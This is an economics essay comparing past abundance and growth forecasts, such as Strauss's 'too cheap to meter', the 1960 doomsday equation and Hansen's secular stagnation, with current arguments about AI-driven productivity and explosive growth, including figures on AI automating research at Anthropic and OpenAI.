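Some defenders of nuclear power say that Strauss meant fusion, which the commission was then studying in secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. The speech dealt with fission, the process that today's reactors use. A few days later, Strauss said on the radio that he hoped to live to see power as cheap as unmetered water. But he had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the power industry was not pleased.

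A *New York Times* reporter who heard the speech wrote that nuclear fuel would soon be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a utility, called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* complained that the phrase would make it harder to explain to customers what they were paying for.

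The utilities were right, because most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, and customers also pay for wires, repairs and staff. In recent years, fuel has cost American nuclear plants roughly half a cent per kilowatt-hour, while households have paid about 17 cents for their electricity. Free fuel would therefore cut about 3% from the bill of a household that used only nuclear power. Strauss would have been right only if reactors and wires had also become almost free. Instead, American reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much to build, after inflation, as those finished around 1970.

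Strauss's comparison with water also shows that a service without a meter can still be expensive. Many households without water meters pay a flat charge, since reservoirs and pipes cost about the same however much water people use. The costs of nuclear plants also vary little with use, so Strauss could have been right that electricity would go unmetered even if households' bills stayed high.

Free electricity would not have made everything else cheap either. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so they would save roughly that much if it were free, before they found new uses for it.

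### Machines that could do any work

In March 1964, ten years after Strauss's speech, a group of academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum predicting abundance from computers. *The Triple Revolution* listed "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, as one of its three revolutions. The group expected cybernation to create almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less human labour. They thought jobs would then no longer work as the main way of distributing income, so they proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income.

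Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He did not expect mass unemployment. He distinguished between what machines could do and what it would be profitable to have them do, and thought people would keep the jobs at which they were relatively best, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services.

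In 1985 computers still couldn't clean a hotel room or hold a conversation. By then American employment had risen to 107 million, from about 69 million in 1964. Simon's date was badly wrong, but his general expectation looks much less foolish now that AI models do professional writing and programming.

Congress had meanwhile set up a commission on automation, whose members included Robert Solow, later known for his remark about computers and productivity. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that technical change had sped up since the war and might speed up again, but that no sharp break had happened and none was likely in the next decade. The commission blamed the high unemployment of previous years mainly on weak demand. Unemployment fell below 4% in 1966, and productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, so the commission's caution was justified. It was still concerned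 enough about workers to recommend a minimum income and public jobs for people who could not find work.

### Intelligence too cheap to meter

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reused Strauss's phrase in his essay "The Gentle Singularity". TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his prediction of "intelligence too cheap to meter". The following month he returned to the theme at a Federal Reserve conference, according to *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

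Altman wrote that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall close to the cost of electricity, and that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours (Beebom's *Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT’s Energy Bill and the Road to Superintelligence*). At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar buys enough electricity for about 17,000 such queries.

But electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of running AI, much as uranium is a small part of the cost of running a reactor. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, including its share of the server, and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Over five years of constant use, at an industrial price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $5,300, or 15% of the total. The price of intelligence can approach the price of electricity only if chips and buildings also become very cheap.

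Altman's answer to this was that the production of data centres would itself become automated. His argument is better than Strauss's, because Strauss gave no comparable reason to expect cheap reactors. But Altman's argument still requires automation to reach chip factories, power stations and mines. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he called energy the binding constraint on building chips.

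AI companies in 2026 still meter intelligence and charge for it by the token. As the price of a given piece of work has fallen, customers have responded by buying more work and harder work.

Altman's larger claim was that with abundant intelligence and energy, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Testing it requires a way to estimate the gain to the whole economy from savings on particular tasks.

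### From one task to the whole economy

If a furniture maker spends 5% of its costs on bookkeeping and AI cuts that expense by 40%, the firm's total costs fall by 2%. Similarly, a country's gain in total factor productivity is about the share of the economy's costs that a technology affects, multiplied by the average saving on those costs. Economists call this Hulten's theorem, and it works well for small changes in a reasonably competitive economy.

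Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to AI. Acemoglu first circulated the estimate in 2024 and built it up like this:

- About 20% of the work in the American economy was exposed to AI.
- It would pay to automate 23% of that work within ten years, which makes 4.6% of the economy.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour was a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving was about 14%.
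- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%, spread over ten years.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because its inputs are based on AI from 2023 or earlier. The 20% came from ratings of what the first GPT-4-class models could help with. The 23% came from a study of image recognition, a different technology. The 27% was the average savings in two experiments with early writing and customer-service tools, which found 40% and 14%.

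AI's progress has made three of the inputs out of date. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a lecture by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives the example of an AI model that beat every human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. Models that can finish a job rather than just help with it expose more work to AI and save more on each task. Falling prices also make automation worthwhile in more places. Better models do not directly change the remaining input, labour's share of costs.

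The last two rows below are illustrations of what larger inputs would imply, not forecasts.

| Case | Share of costs affected | Average saving | Total gain | Gain per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Half of the exposed work | 10% | 30% | 3% | 0.3 points |
| All of the exposed work | 20% | 40% | 8% | 0.8 points |

The last row is demanding because it requires AI to save about three quarters of the labour cost of a fifth of the economy. Its result is close to the 0.7 points a year that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024, when they questioned Acemoglu's inputs.

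The rule can also fail badly when a technology lets people reorganise their work. When factories went electric, power was such a small share of costs that even free power would have saved a manufacturer 3% at most. Yet firms that put a motor on each machine often raised output by 20 or 30% by rearranging the factory. Acemoglu's method estimates what AI saves on the work people do now, so it could miss a similar gain.

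### When half the work is instant

Multiplying a share by a saving becomes less accurate as the saving grows. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a laboratory where AI summarises papers but people still pipette fluids into test tubes. Suppose each experiment takes a scientist five hours of reading and five hours at the bench. If AI makes the reading instant, the scientist can do at most twice as many experiments, because each one still takes five hours of bench work.

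In general, if a fraction s of a fixed sequence of work becomes instant, and people spend the time they save on the rest, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level:

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Output (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Sceptics and optimists can both cite the table, because most of the possible gain comes from the last few tasks. Perfect automation of half the work only doubles output (second row), but between the last two rows, automating another 9% of the work multiplies output by ten.

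Jones calls tasks like the bench work "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his point that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

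The share of income that businesses spend on computers fits this account. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Computers became so cheap that firms spend a smaller share on them, even though they use vastly more computing power. As that share falls, each further improvement saves less. By the cost-share rule, halving the price of computing would now save 1.5% of costs, compared with about 2.2% in 2000.

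Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. They base this on studies of how well machines substitute for workers, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18 or 19%.

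That last figure seems too low, because "nothing else changed" means that everyone who used to do cognitive work produces nothing afterwards. In the laboratory, output doubled because the scientist moved to the bench. If all the displaced workers could move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%, even with no extra machinery. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so at first the gain would probably fall between the two figures, still much smaller than the word "infinite" suggests.

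The prices of things that AI can't supply may rise. Suppose a $500,000 house includes $200,000 for land, $200,000 for materials and building work, and $100,000 for office work (design, permits, finance and selling). If AI makes the office work free, the house costs 20% less. If robots then make the materials and building work free too, the buyer still pays for the land, and richer buyers will bid more for the same sites.

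Something similar can happen to workers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and their other tasks became more valuable as the reading got easier. Jones expects the opposite for drivers if AI takes over the whole job.

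### Could AI remove the bottlenecks too?

The best reply to Jones is that AI may not be an input like uranium or the computers of the 1970s. A better calculator still can't do the bench work, but a sufficiently general AI, with robots, could. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what follows if computers can eventually do every kind of work and the supply of computing power keeps growing. (Restrepo, a Yale economist, discloses that he advises Anthropic on economics.)

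Restrepo argues that people could not keep any essential job to themselves forever, even the jobs that AI does relatively badly, which Simon expected them to keep. AI's share of the work would keep expanding while the number of people stayed about the same, so the jobs done only by people would become a bottleneck. It would then be worth using computing power for those jobs too, however inefficiently.

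Suppose the economy needs equal amounts of two kinds of work, and AI needs 1 unit of computing power per task for the first kind and 99 for the second. With 100 units it can do one task of each kind, and with 200 it can do two. AI's weakness at the second kind greatly lowers output, but output still doubles whenever computing power does. Human workers could continue in non-essential jobs, such as crafts or hospitality, without slowing the rest of the economy.

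Jones and Tonetti accept much of this. In their simulations, growth can eventually explode if machines take over every task, but only after the last weak links have gone. If automation merely continues as in the past, average income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas spread equally across all tasks in their model, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests treating AI as an additional workforce that firms can expand by investing, which would ease the shortage of human labour. Both suggestions are sensible, though Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

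The two sides therefore disagree more about whether and how soon AI can remove nearly all bottlenecks than about how bottlenecks work. Experts generally seem to disagree in a similar way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not about how fast AI will improve.

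The difference between "nearly all" and "all" matters a great deal here. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation*, written by someone who takes radically faster progress seriously, concedes that if AI could do only 99% of what science needs, the remaining 1% might hold back the rest. Its examples include running experiments and getting regulatory approval.

Economy-wide averages may not reveal a bottleneck task in advance. The forecaster Matthew Barnett has argued that AI could raise output enormously if work that people can do remotely substitutes easily for other work. The reply *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that an average figure for how easily they substitute can't rule out a bottleneck in a single task.

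Restrepo's result is also about the long run. He puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's total at about 10^21, enough for 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching 8 billion people would take at least 80,000 times as much. The total has grown since his estimate, and AI models do some tasks with far less computing than a brain seems to use, so the real gap may be much smaller. But expanding computing power would also take chips and electricity on an enormous scale, and Restrepo's model doesn't include a fixed supply of land or minerals that could limit growth.

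Even if AI removes every bottleneck, the abundance might not be general. In Restrepo's model, wages are higher on average than before such AI existed, because hiring a person saves costly computing power. But wages then stop growing with the economy, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of computing power. People who own none of it would need a share of the proceeds through taxes and benefits, which is roughly what *The Triple Revolution* proposed in 1964.

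## The claim that growth will keep accelerating

An AI that could do every kind of work could also do research, including research on better AI. Some economists and AI developers think growth would then keep speeding up, with the economy doubling in ten years, then five, then two. In 1960 three engineers made the same kind of calculation about the world's population, and their formula gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

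### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that a crowded population grows more slowly, because its members compete for food. The three engineers suggested that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. If N is the population, t is the year, and a and k are constants, their assumption is:

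dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

If the exponent were exactly 1, this would be ordinary exponential growth, with the same percentage rate every year, and N would never become infinite. Any exponent above 1 makes the percentage rate rise as N rises. Moving N to one side and integrating gives:

k × N^(−1/k) = a × (t0 − t), so N = C / (t0 − t)^k, where C = (k/a)^k

In hyperbolic growth, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero as the year t approaches t0, so the population goes to infinity. When k is 1, each doubling takes half of the time left before t0. A population with 1,600 years left doubles in 800 years, then in 400, then in 200, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings fits into 1,600 years.

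The best fit gave C = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula stayed fairly accurate for decades. On 11 July 1987, 27 years after the paper came out, the world's population passed five billion, according to BRF's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. With 39.3 years remaining at that point, the formula gives 1.79 × 10^11 / 39.3^0.99, or 4.7 billion, which is 6% too low.

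| Year | Population in the formula | Actual or estimated population | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 billion | about 0.3 billion | 0.05% |
| 1693 | 0.57 billion | 0.58 billion | 0.3% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.06 billion | 29% |

The formula predicted an infinite population in November 2026, when the world had about 8.3 billion people. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the latest year within the margin of error, the formula gives about 21 billion people for 2023.

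The first row shows that the formula also fit the distant past less well than it seemed to. The estimate of about 300 million people two thousand years ago, from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), is three times what the formula gives. Von Foerster and his colleagues joked that their formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

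They meant the paper as a warning about what would happen if the population kept growing as it had. They expected farming technology to keep up with population growth, and people to eventually be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. They were right about food, unlike *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 bestseller that predicted mass famine.

To stop population growth, von Foerster and his colleagues wanted society to build a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, and most countries got there without such taxes. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that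 von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and was mainly interested in how a society might regulate itself.

### Why it fitted, and what broke

The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation in a 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once, so a better plough raises the harvest by the same percentage however many farmers there are. If twice as many people have twice as many ideas a year, the harvest grows at twice the percentage rate. When food limits the population, the population grows as fast as the harvest. Its growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is the formula with k = 1.

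Kremer also used a natural experiment to test his theory. When the ice melted about twelve thousand years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people have more ideas, the regions with the most people should have advanced furthest by 1500, and that is roughly what European explorers found. This is suggestive, but there were only a handful of regions, and Eurasia's more useful crops and animals could also help explain its lead.

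The last link in this chain broke in the twentieth century, first in rich countries and then across most of the world. Harvests kept growing, but parents no longer had more children as their incomes rose. More of their children survived, more women had schooling and paid work, and contraception improved. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, just after the paper came out, and is now below 1%.

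The slowdown took a long time to show in the population totals. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence from the formula to the late 1970s, while Gibbs quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who dates it to around 1993. The two dates mark different events. Actual growth fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was already ahead of the formula by then, so the formula's total didn't overtake the real one until 1993. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, even though growth had been slowing for about twenty years.

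### Yakovenko's version

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise with modern estimates going back to 10,000 BC. He plotted 1/N instead of N because this turns a hyperbola into a straight line heading for zero, which makes any departure from it easy to see.

Yakovenko found that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000. That curve reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. Growth had also accelerated before 1700, but much more gradually, and around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled relative to the earlier curve. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and he shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000.

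This matters for AI because the argument that growth naturally accelerates relies heavily on growth having accelerated throughout history. A slow curve followed by a sudden change to a faster one looks more like a one-off event than a single feedback loop. But Yakovenko's evidence can't show that energy, rather than ideas, caused the change. More people burn more coal, so population and coal use would rise together in either case, and coal wasn't much use until someone invented the steam engine.

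Yakovenko's own forecast shows how hard it is to stop extrapolating. After 2000 the data depart from the straight line, so he fits a new curve, in which the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. His figure for 2023 is 8.06 billion, and the world adds about 70 million people a year, so the population has probably passed his maximum already. It would then have to shrink by about 75 million people a year for 32 years. A little over 60 million people die each year now, so even with an ageing population, births would have to fall almost to zero or deaths would have to rise enormously. The United Nations expects a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). Yakovenko allows that the decline might come a decade or two later than he forecasts.

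He also suggests why the acceleration had to end about when it did. On a hyperbola, the time the population needs to grow by a given proportion keeps shrinking. Eventually it becomes shorter than a human lifetime, and people can't reproduce faster than that. This seems right as an upper limit, though parents stopped well short of it.

### The argument about AI

The case for renewed acceleration uses the same history. It goes roughly like this:

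1. New ideas come from people who look for them, and more researchers find more ideas.
2. Until about a century ago, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth accelerated.
3. Richer families then chose to have fewer children. Output stopped producing extra people, and the acceleration ended.
4. AI will be able to do research as well as people can.
5. Companies can then turn output into researchers again, by buying computers.
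6. So growth will accelerate again, until something else stops it.

Some people support the second premise by fitting curves to the size of the world economy. Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic output were both on course to become infinite in about 2052, give or take ten years. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), used estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and a model that allows for random shocks, and got a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the economy is less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast.

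These fits are not independent, since they use much of the same history, and the estimates for early centuries are largely guesswork. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data before 1500 are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a long flat period followed by the Industrial Revolution. The figures for the year 1 in the table above support his doubts, since two estimates of the same population differ by a factor of three.

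The third premise has better support. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that standard theories of growth through research predict slower output growth when population growth slows, and this is broadly what happened in the late twentieth century. The world economy grew by almost 5% a year in the decades after the Second World War and by about 3% more recently. But part of the faster postwar growth came from Europe and Japan rebuilding and catching up, which has nothing to do with the number of researchers.

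### If ideas get harder to find

A common objection to the claim that growth will keep accelerating is that the easy discoveries come first. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that the output of ideas per researcher halves about every 13 years across the American economy.

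Erdil and Besiroglu build this into their model. Output Y depends on productivity A and on capital K, which includes the computers that do the work of people:

Y = A × K^β

Research raises A, but each further improvement is harder. In their notation, productivity eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as spending on research, and they take a value of about 0.32 from Bloom's work. Growth keeps accelerating if

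λ/φ + β > 1

If a country increases both its capital and its research by 10% and output rises by more than 10%, it can increase both by a larger percentage next time, and growth keeps accelerating. If output rises by less than 10%, growth slows.

| Who does the work | β | Gain in output from 10% more capital and research | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does research, people do most other work | 0.33 | 3.3% + 3.2% = 6.5% | No |
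| AI does most work, but land, minerals or people still matter a lot | 0.6 | 6% + 3.2% = 9.2% | No |
| AI does nearly all work | 0.9 | 9% + 3.2% = 12.2% | Yes |
| AI does all work and nothing is in fixed supply | 1 | 10% + 3.2% = 13.2% | Yes |

So ideas can get much harder to find without preventing acceleration, provided β is above 0.68. But the first row counts against a common version of the optimists' argument. AI that automates research and little else would speed up growth for a while, but on these numbers growth would not keep accelerating unless AI also did most of the work in factories, in hospitals and on building sites.

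The optimists' best reply is that 0.32 is an average for the whole economy, and research on AI software may have much higher returns. If λ/φ were above 1 in software, AI could keep improving itself faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. Whether economic growth also accelerated would still depend on β.

The formula also favors AI because it multiplies its inputs, so enough computers can always make up for a shortage of something else. Jones disputes this in his argument about weak links.

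### Two shortcuts to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu have a second argument that needs no new ideas at all. A country can't build more workers today, but it could build AI workers, and if they are cheap enough, the workforce grows explosively just through investment. In their model the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the country saves and invests. They assume that an AI needs as much computing as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices that cost about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20% is enough, and many countries save that much.

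The result depends heavily on the cost. At $50,000 a worker, the country would have to save 46% of its output. Restrepo's lowest estimate for the brain is 10^16 operations a second. That would cost $150,000 at the same prices, and the country would have to save everything it produced. But computing gets cheaper over the long run.

Their last argument is about speed. If AI automated most work within ten years and raised output tenfold, the economy would grow by about 26% a year during that decade. This would be a one-time rise in the level of output, so the boom would end, but people would still be ten times richer.

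Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, such as regulation and people's preference for things made by humans. They conclude that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are "about even". They report that Tom Davidson, in a 2021 study, put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. They also cite Robin Hanson's 2001 calculation that machine intelligence might raise growth from 4.3% a year to about 40%. These are judgements about models that, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, economists have only been able to test at ordinary growth rates.

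### Experiments take time

Growth models usually treat research as something one can buy more of. But even a million AI researchers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. They can run many trials at once, but they can't use the results of one to design the next until the first has finished.

Better researchers need fewer experiments. A physicist who can rule out nine of ten ideas by calculation has to test only one. How much AI helps therefore depends partly on how well it chooses experiments, which people have started to measure.

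### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in the statistics that growth would accelerate. If an acceleration were coming, productivity growth should be rising. The owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of national income, because machines would be replacing workers, and computers and software should make up a growing share of that capital. Nordhaus found that most of the tests were negative. Where the trend was in the predicted direction, it was so slow that any acceleration seemed to be many decades away.

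The same tests give mixed results in 2026. Productivity is not clearly growing faster than before, and businesses spend a smaller share of income on computers than they did in 2000. But capital's share of income has probably gone up, because labour costs per unit of output have risen more slowly than prices.

These tests would detect an acceleration late because they measure the whole economy. If automated research does speed up growth, the first signs should appear inside the AI companies.

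### AI doing AI research

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Led" roughly means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic got the 26% figure. In July, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had automated it. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

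A model is not ideal for grading its own maker's use of it, but if its standards stayed the same, the rise since February is still informative. The share can't keep rising at that rate, because another 26-fold increase would take it to 676%. The remaining tasks are presumably harder.

The effect on the pace of research is smaller than these shares suggest. In August Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)). This is about what one would expect, since the company would get a third more done if a quarter of the work became instant and the rest stayed the same.

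OpenAI instead measures how many research tasks its agents finish without help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that they finished 46% of the tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of task, from 79% for watching over training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks that they think an agent can do, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length would be lower.

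OpenAI's median researcher also used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year. The real cost to OpenAI is lower, but this is still a small-scale example of the argument's fifth premise, because the company is turning money directly into research labour.

AI models are getting better at choosing what to try next, which once seemed like the part of research that people would keep longest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem, and the figure for the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Anthropic also used its own records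 to compare Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult moments, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

These results weaken the objection about experiments, at least for research done on computers. They are much weaker evidence about medicine or materials, where a bad choice of experiment wastes months and the model can't check its guesses overnight. The trend also covers only ten months. Doubling every three months means a 16-fold gain each year, but a hard question must require some minimum number of experiments.

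### What the laboratories forecast

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which AI fully takes over its own improvement and only computing power limits the pace. That is still a serious limit, because adding computing power requires building chip factories and power stations.

Few heads of AI companies put a number on economic growth. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. At 15%, an economy quadruples in ten years. In December 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote that double-digit growth was coming within 12 to 18 months, and that triple-digit growth, which would at least double the economy every year, was possible in about five years.

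Musk's forecast is easier to test than Amodei's, which has no date. The American economy grew at a strong annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and that rate would have to more than double by the middle of 2027 for Musk to be right.

### Which premises the 1960 failure bears on

The failure of the doomsday equation weakens any forecast that relies on the curve alone. The formula matched 24 estimates to within about 7%, seemed to cover two thousand years, and stayed accurate for three decades after its publication. Its prediction that population would become infinite in 2026 was still wrong. Roodman's date of 2047 and Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 deserve little weight because they come from the same kind of fit.

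The slowdown does not refute the argument about AI, though, because the argument's third premise is that growth stopped accelerating when more output stopped leading to more people. If growth had kept accelerating after families became smaller, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The slowdown supports the theory only weakly, because we would also see it if ideas had become harder to find.

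We have to judge the fourth premise, that AI can do research, by evidence about AI rather than birth rates. In 2026, that evidence mostly favours the optimists.

The fifth premise is a closer parallel. In 1960 people argued about whether food or space would run out, but the link broke because parents wanted fewer children. A company that can make money by running more AI researchers has no such reason to stop. But governments might make it stop, or companies might agree to stop together. Amodei has called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, and Anthropic expects its figures for automated research to change if one happens. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth but would probably require lasting cooperation between countries, which is hard to maintain when each could gain by leaving.

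The comparison is most useful for the sixth premise. Any formula that reaches infinity at a finite date must fail before that date. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the 1960 hyperbola as an approximation that holds only while the population is fairly small, so it is least reliable near the date it predicts. But growth of only about 20 to 30% a year would be explosive, and the limit on AI may be much higher than the limit on people. No large population has grown by much more than 4% a year for long, whereas the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in one year.

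The rest of the economy can't be copied as software can. If output grew 30% a year, it would double every 2.6 years, and the country's power stations, factories and machines would have to double about as often unless each one became much more productive. A single chip factory now takes roughly that long to build.

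## How often optimists and sceptics have been wrong

The doomsday equation, Fisher's plateau and "too cheap to meter" are famous because they failed. People rarely retell forecasts that came true, because the outcome soon seems ordinary, and they forget most warnings that proved wrong. Anyone who learns about technology booms from famous stories will therefore think optimists are wrong more often than they are.

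A list of twenty booms that burst doesn't show how often booms burst. The failure rate is 100% if there were only twenty booms, but 10% if there were two hundred. Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to explain this problem in *Bubbles and Crashes*. Even if most winners of the Triple Crown, a set of three American races, ate more oats than vegetables, that would be no reason to feed a horse oats, because the losers may have eaten the same.

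It can also be hard to say whether the optimists or the sceptics were wrong. The online shop Pets.com went into liquidation in 2000, within a year of selling shares to the public, and became a standard example of dot-com folly. Its backers lost their money, but they were right that customers would buy pet supplies online. By 2025, 55% of pet food sales took place online, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Decoding the AI Bubble*.

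### Pessimists who were wrong

In December 1938 Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, told the American Economic Association that the country faced "secular stagnation", a lasting shortage of investment. A new recession had just pushed unemployment back to nearly a fifth of the workforce. Hansen reasoned that an economy has full employment only if businesses invest as much as people want to save. Population growth, new territory and new inventions had driven investment in the past. But the frontier had closed, and the population had grown by only about 9 million in the 1930s, down from 17 million in the 1920s. That left inventions, and Hansen saw no new industry coming that would need as much capital as railways or cars had.

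The population then grew by 19 million in the 1940s and 28 million in the 1950s, and unemployment in the 1950s averaged about 4.5%. Hansen had assumed that the low birth rate would last, but it was partly a result of the Depression. He also underrated technology, which Field later showed was advancing quickly at the time. But Hansen had wanted the government to spend more to fill the gap, and federal spending rose from about 8% of GDP in 1938 to about 17% in the 1950s, so his forecast never had a fair test.

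In 1943 Paul Samuelson, who had studied under Hansen, warned that the end of the war would bring "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" that any economy had ever faced if the government quickly sent soldiers home, dropped price controls and cut its spending. The government was buying a large share of what the country produced. Once it stopped, workers in arms factories would lose their wages and spend less, and other workers would then lose their jobs too.

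The government did roughly what Samuelson had warned against. Federal spending fell from about 41% of GDP in 1945 to 14% in 1947, and more than ten million people left the armed forces. But unemployment in 1946 was only 3.9%. Households had saved more than a fifth of their after-tax income during the war because there were few cars or houses to buy. They now spent freely, so the pre-war link between income and spending was a poor guide to their behaviour. Unemployment also stayed low because many wartime workers left the labour force and veterans went to college.

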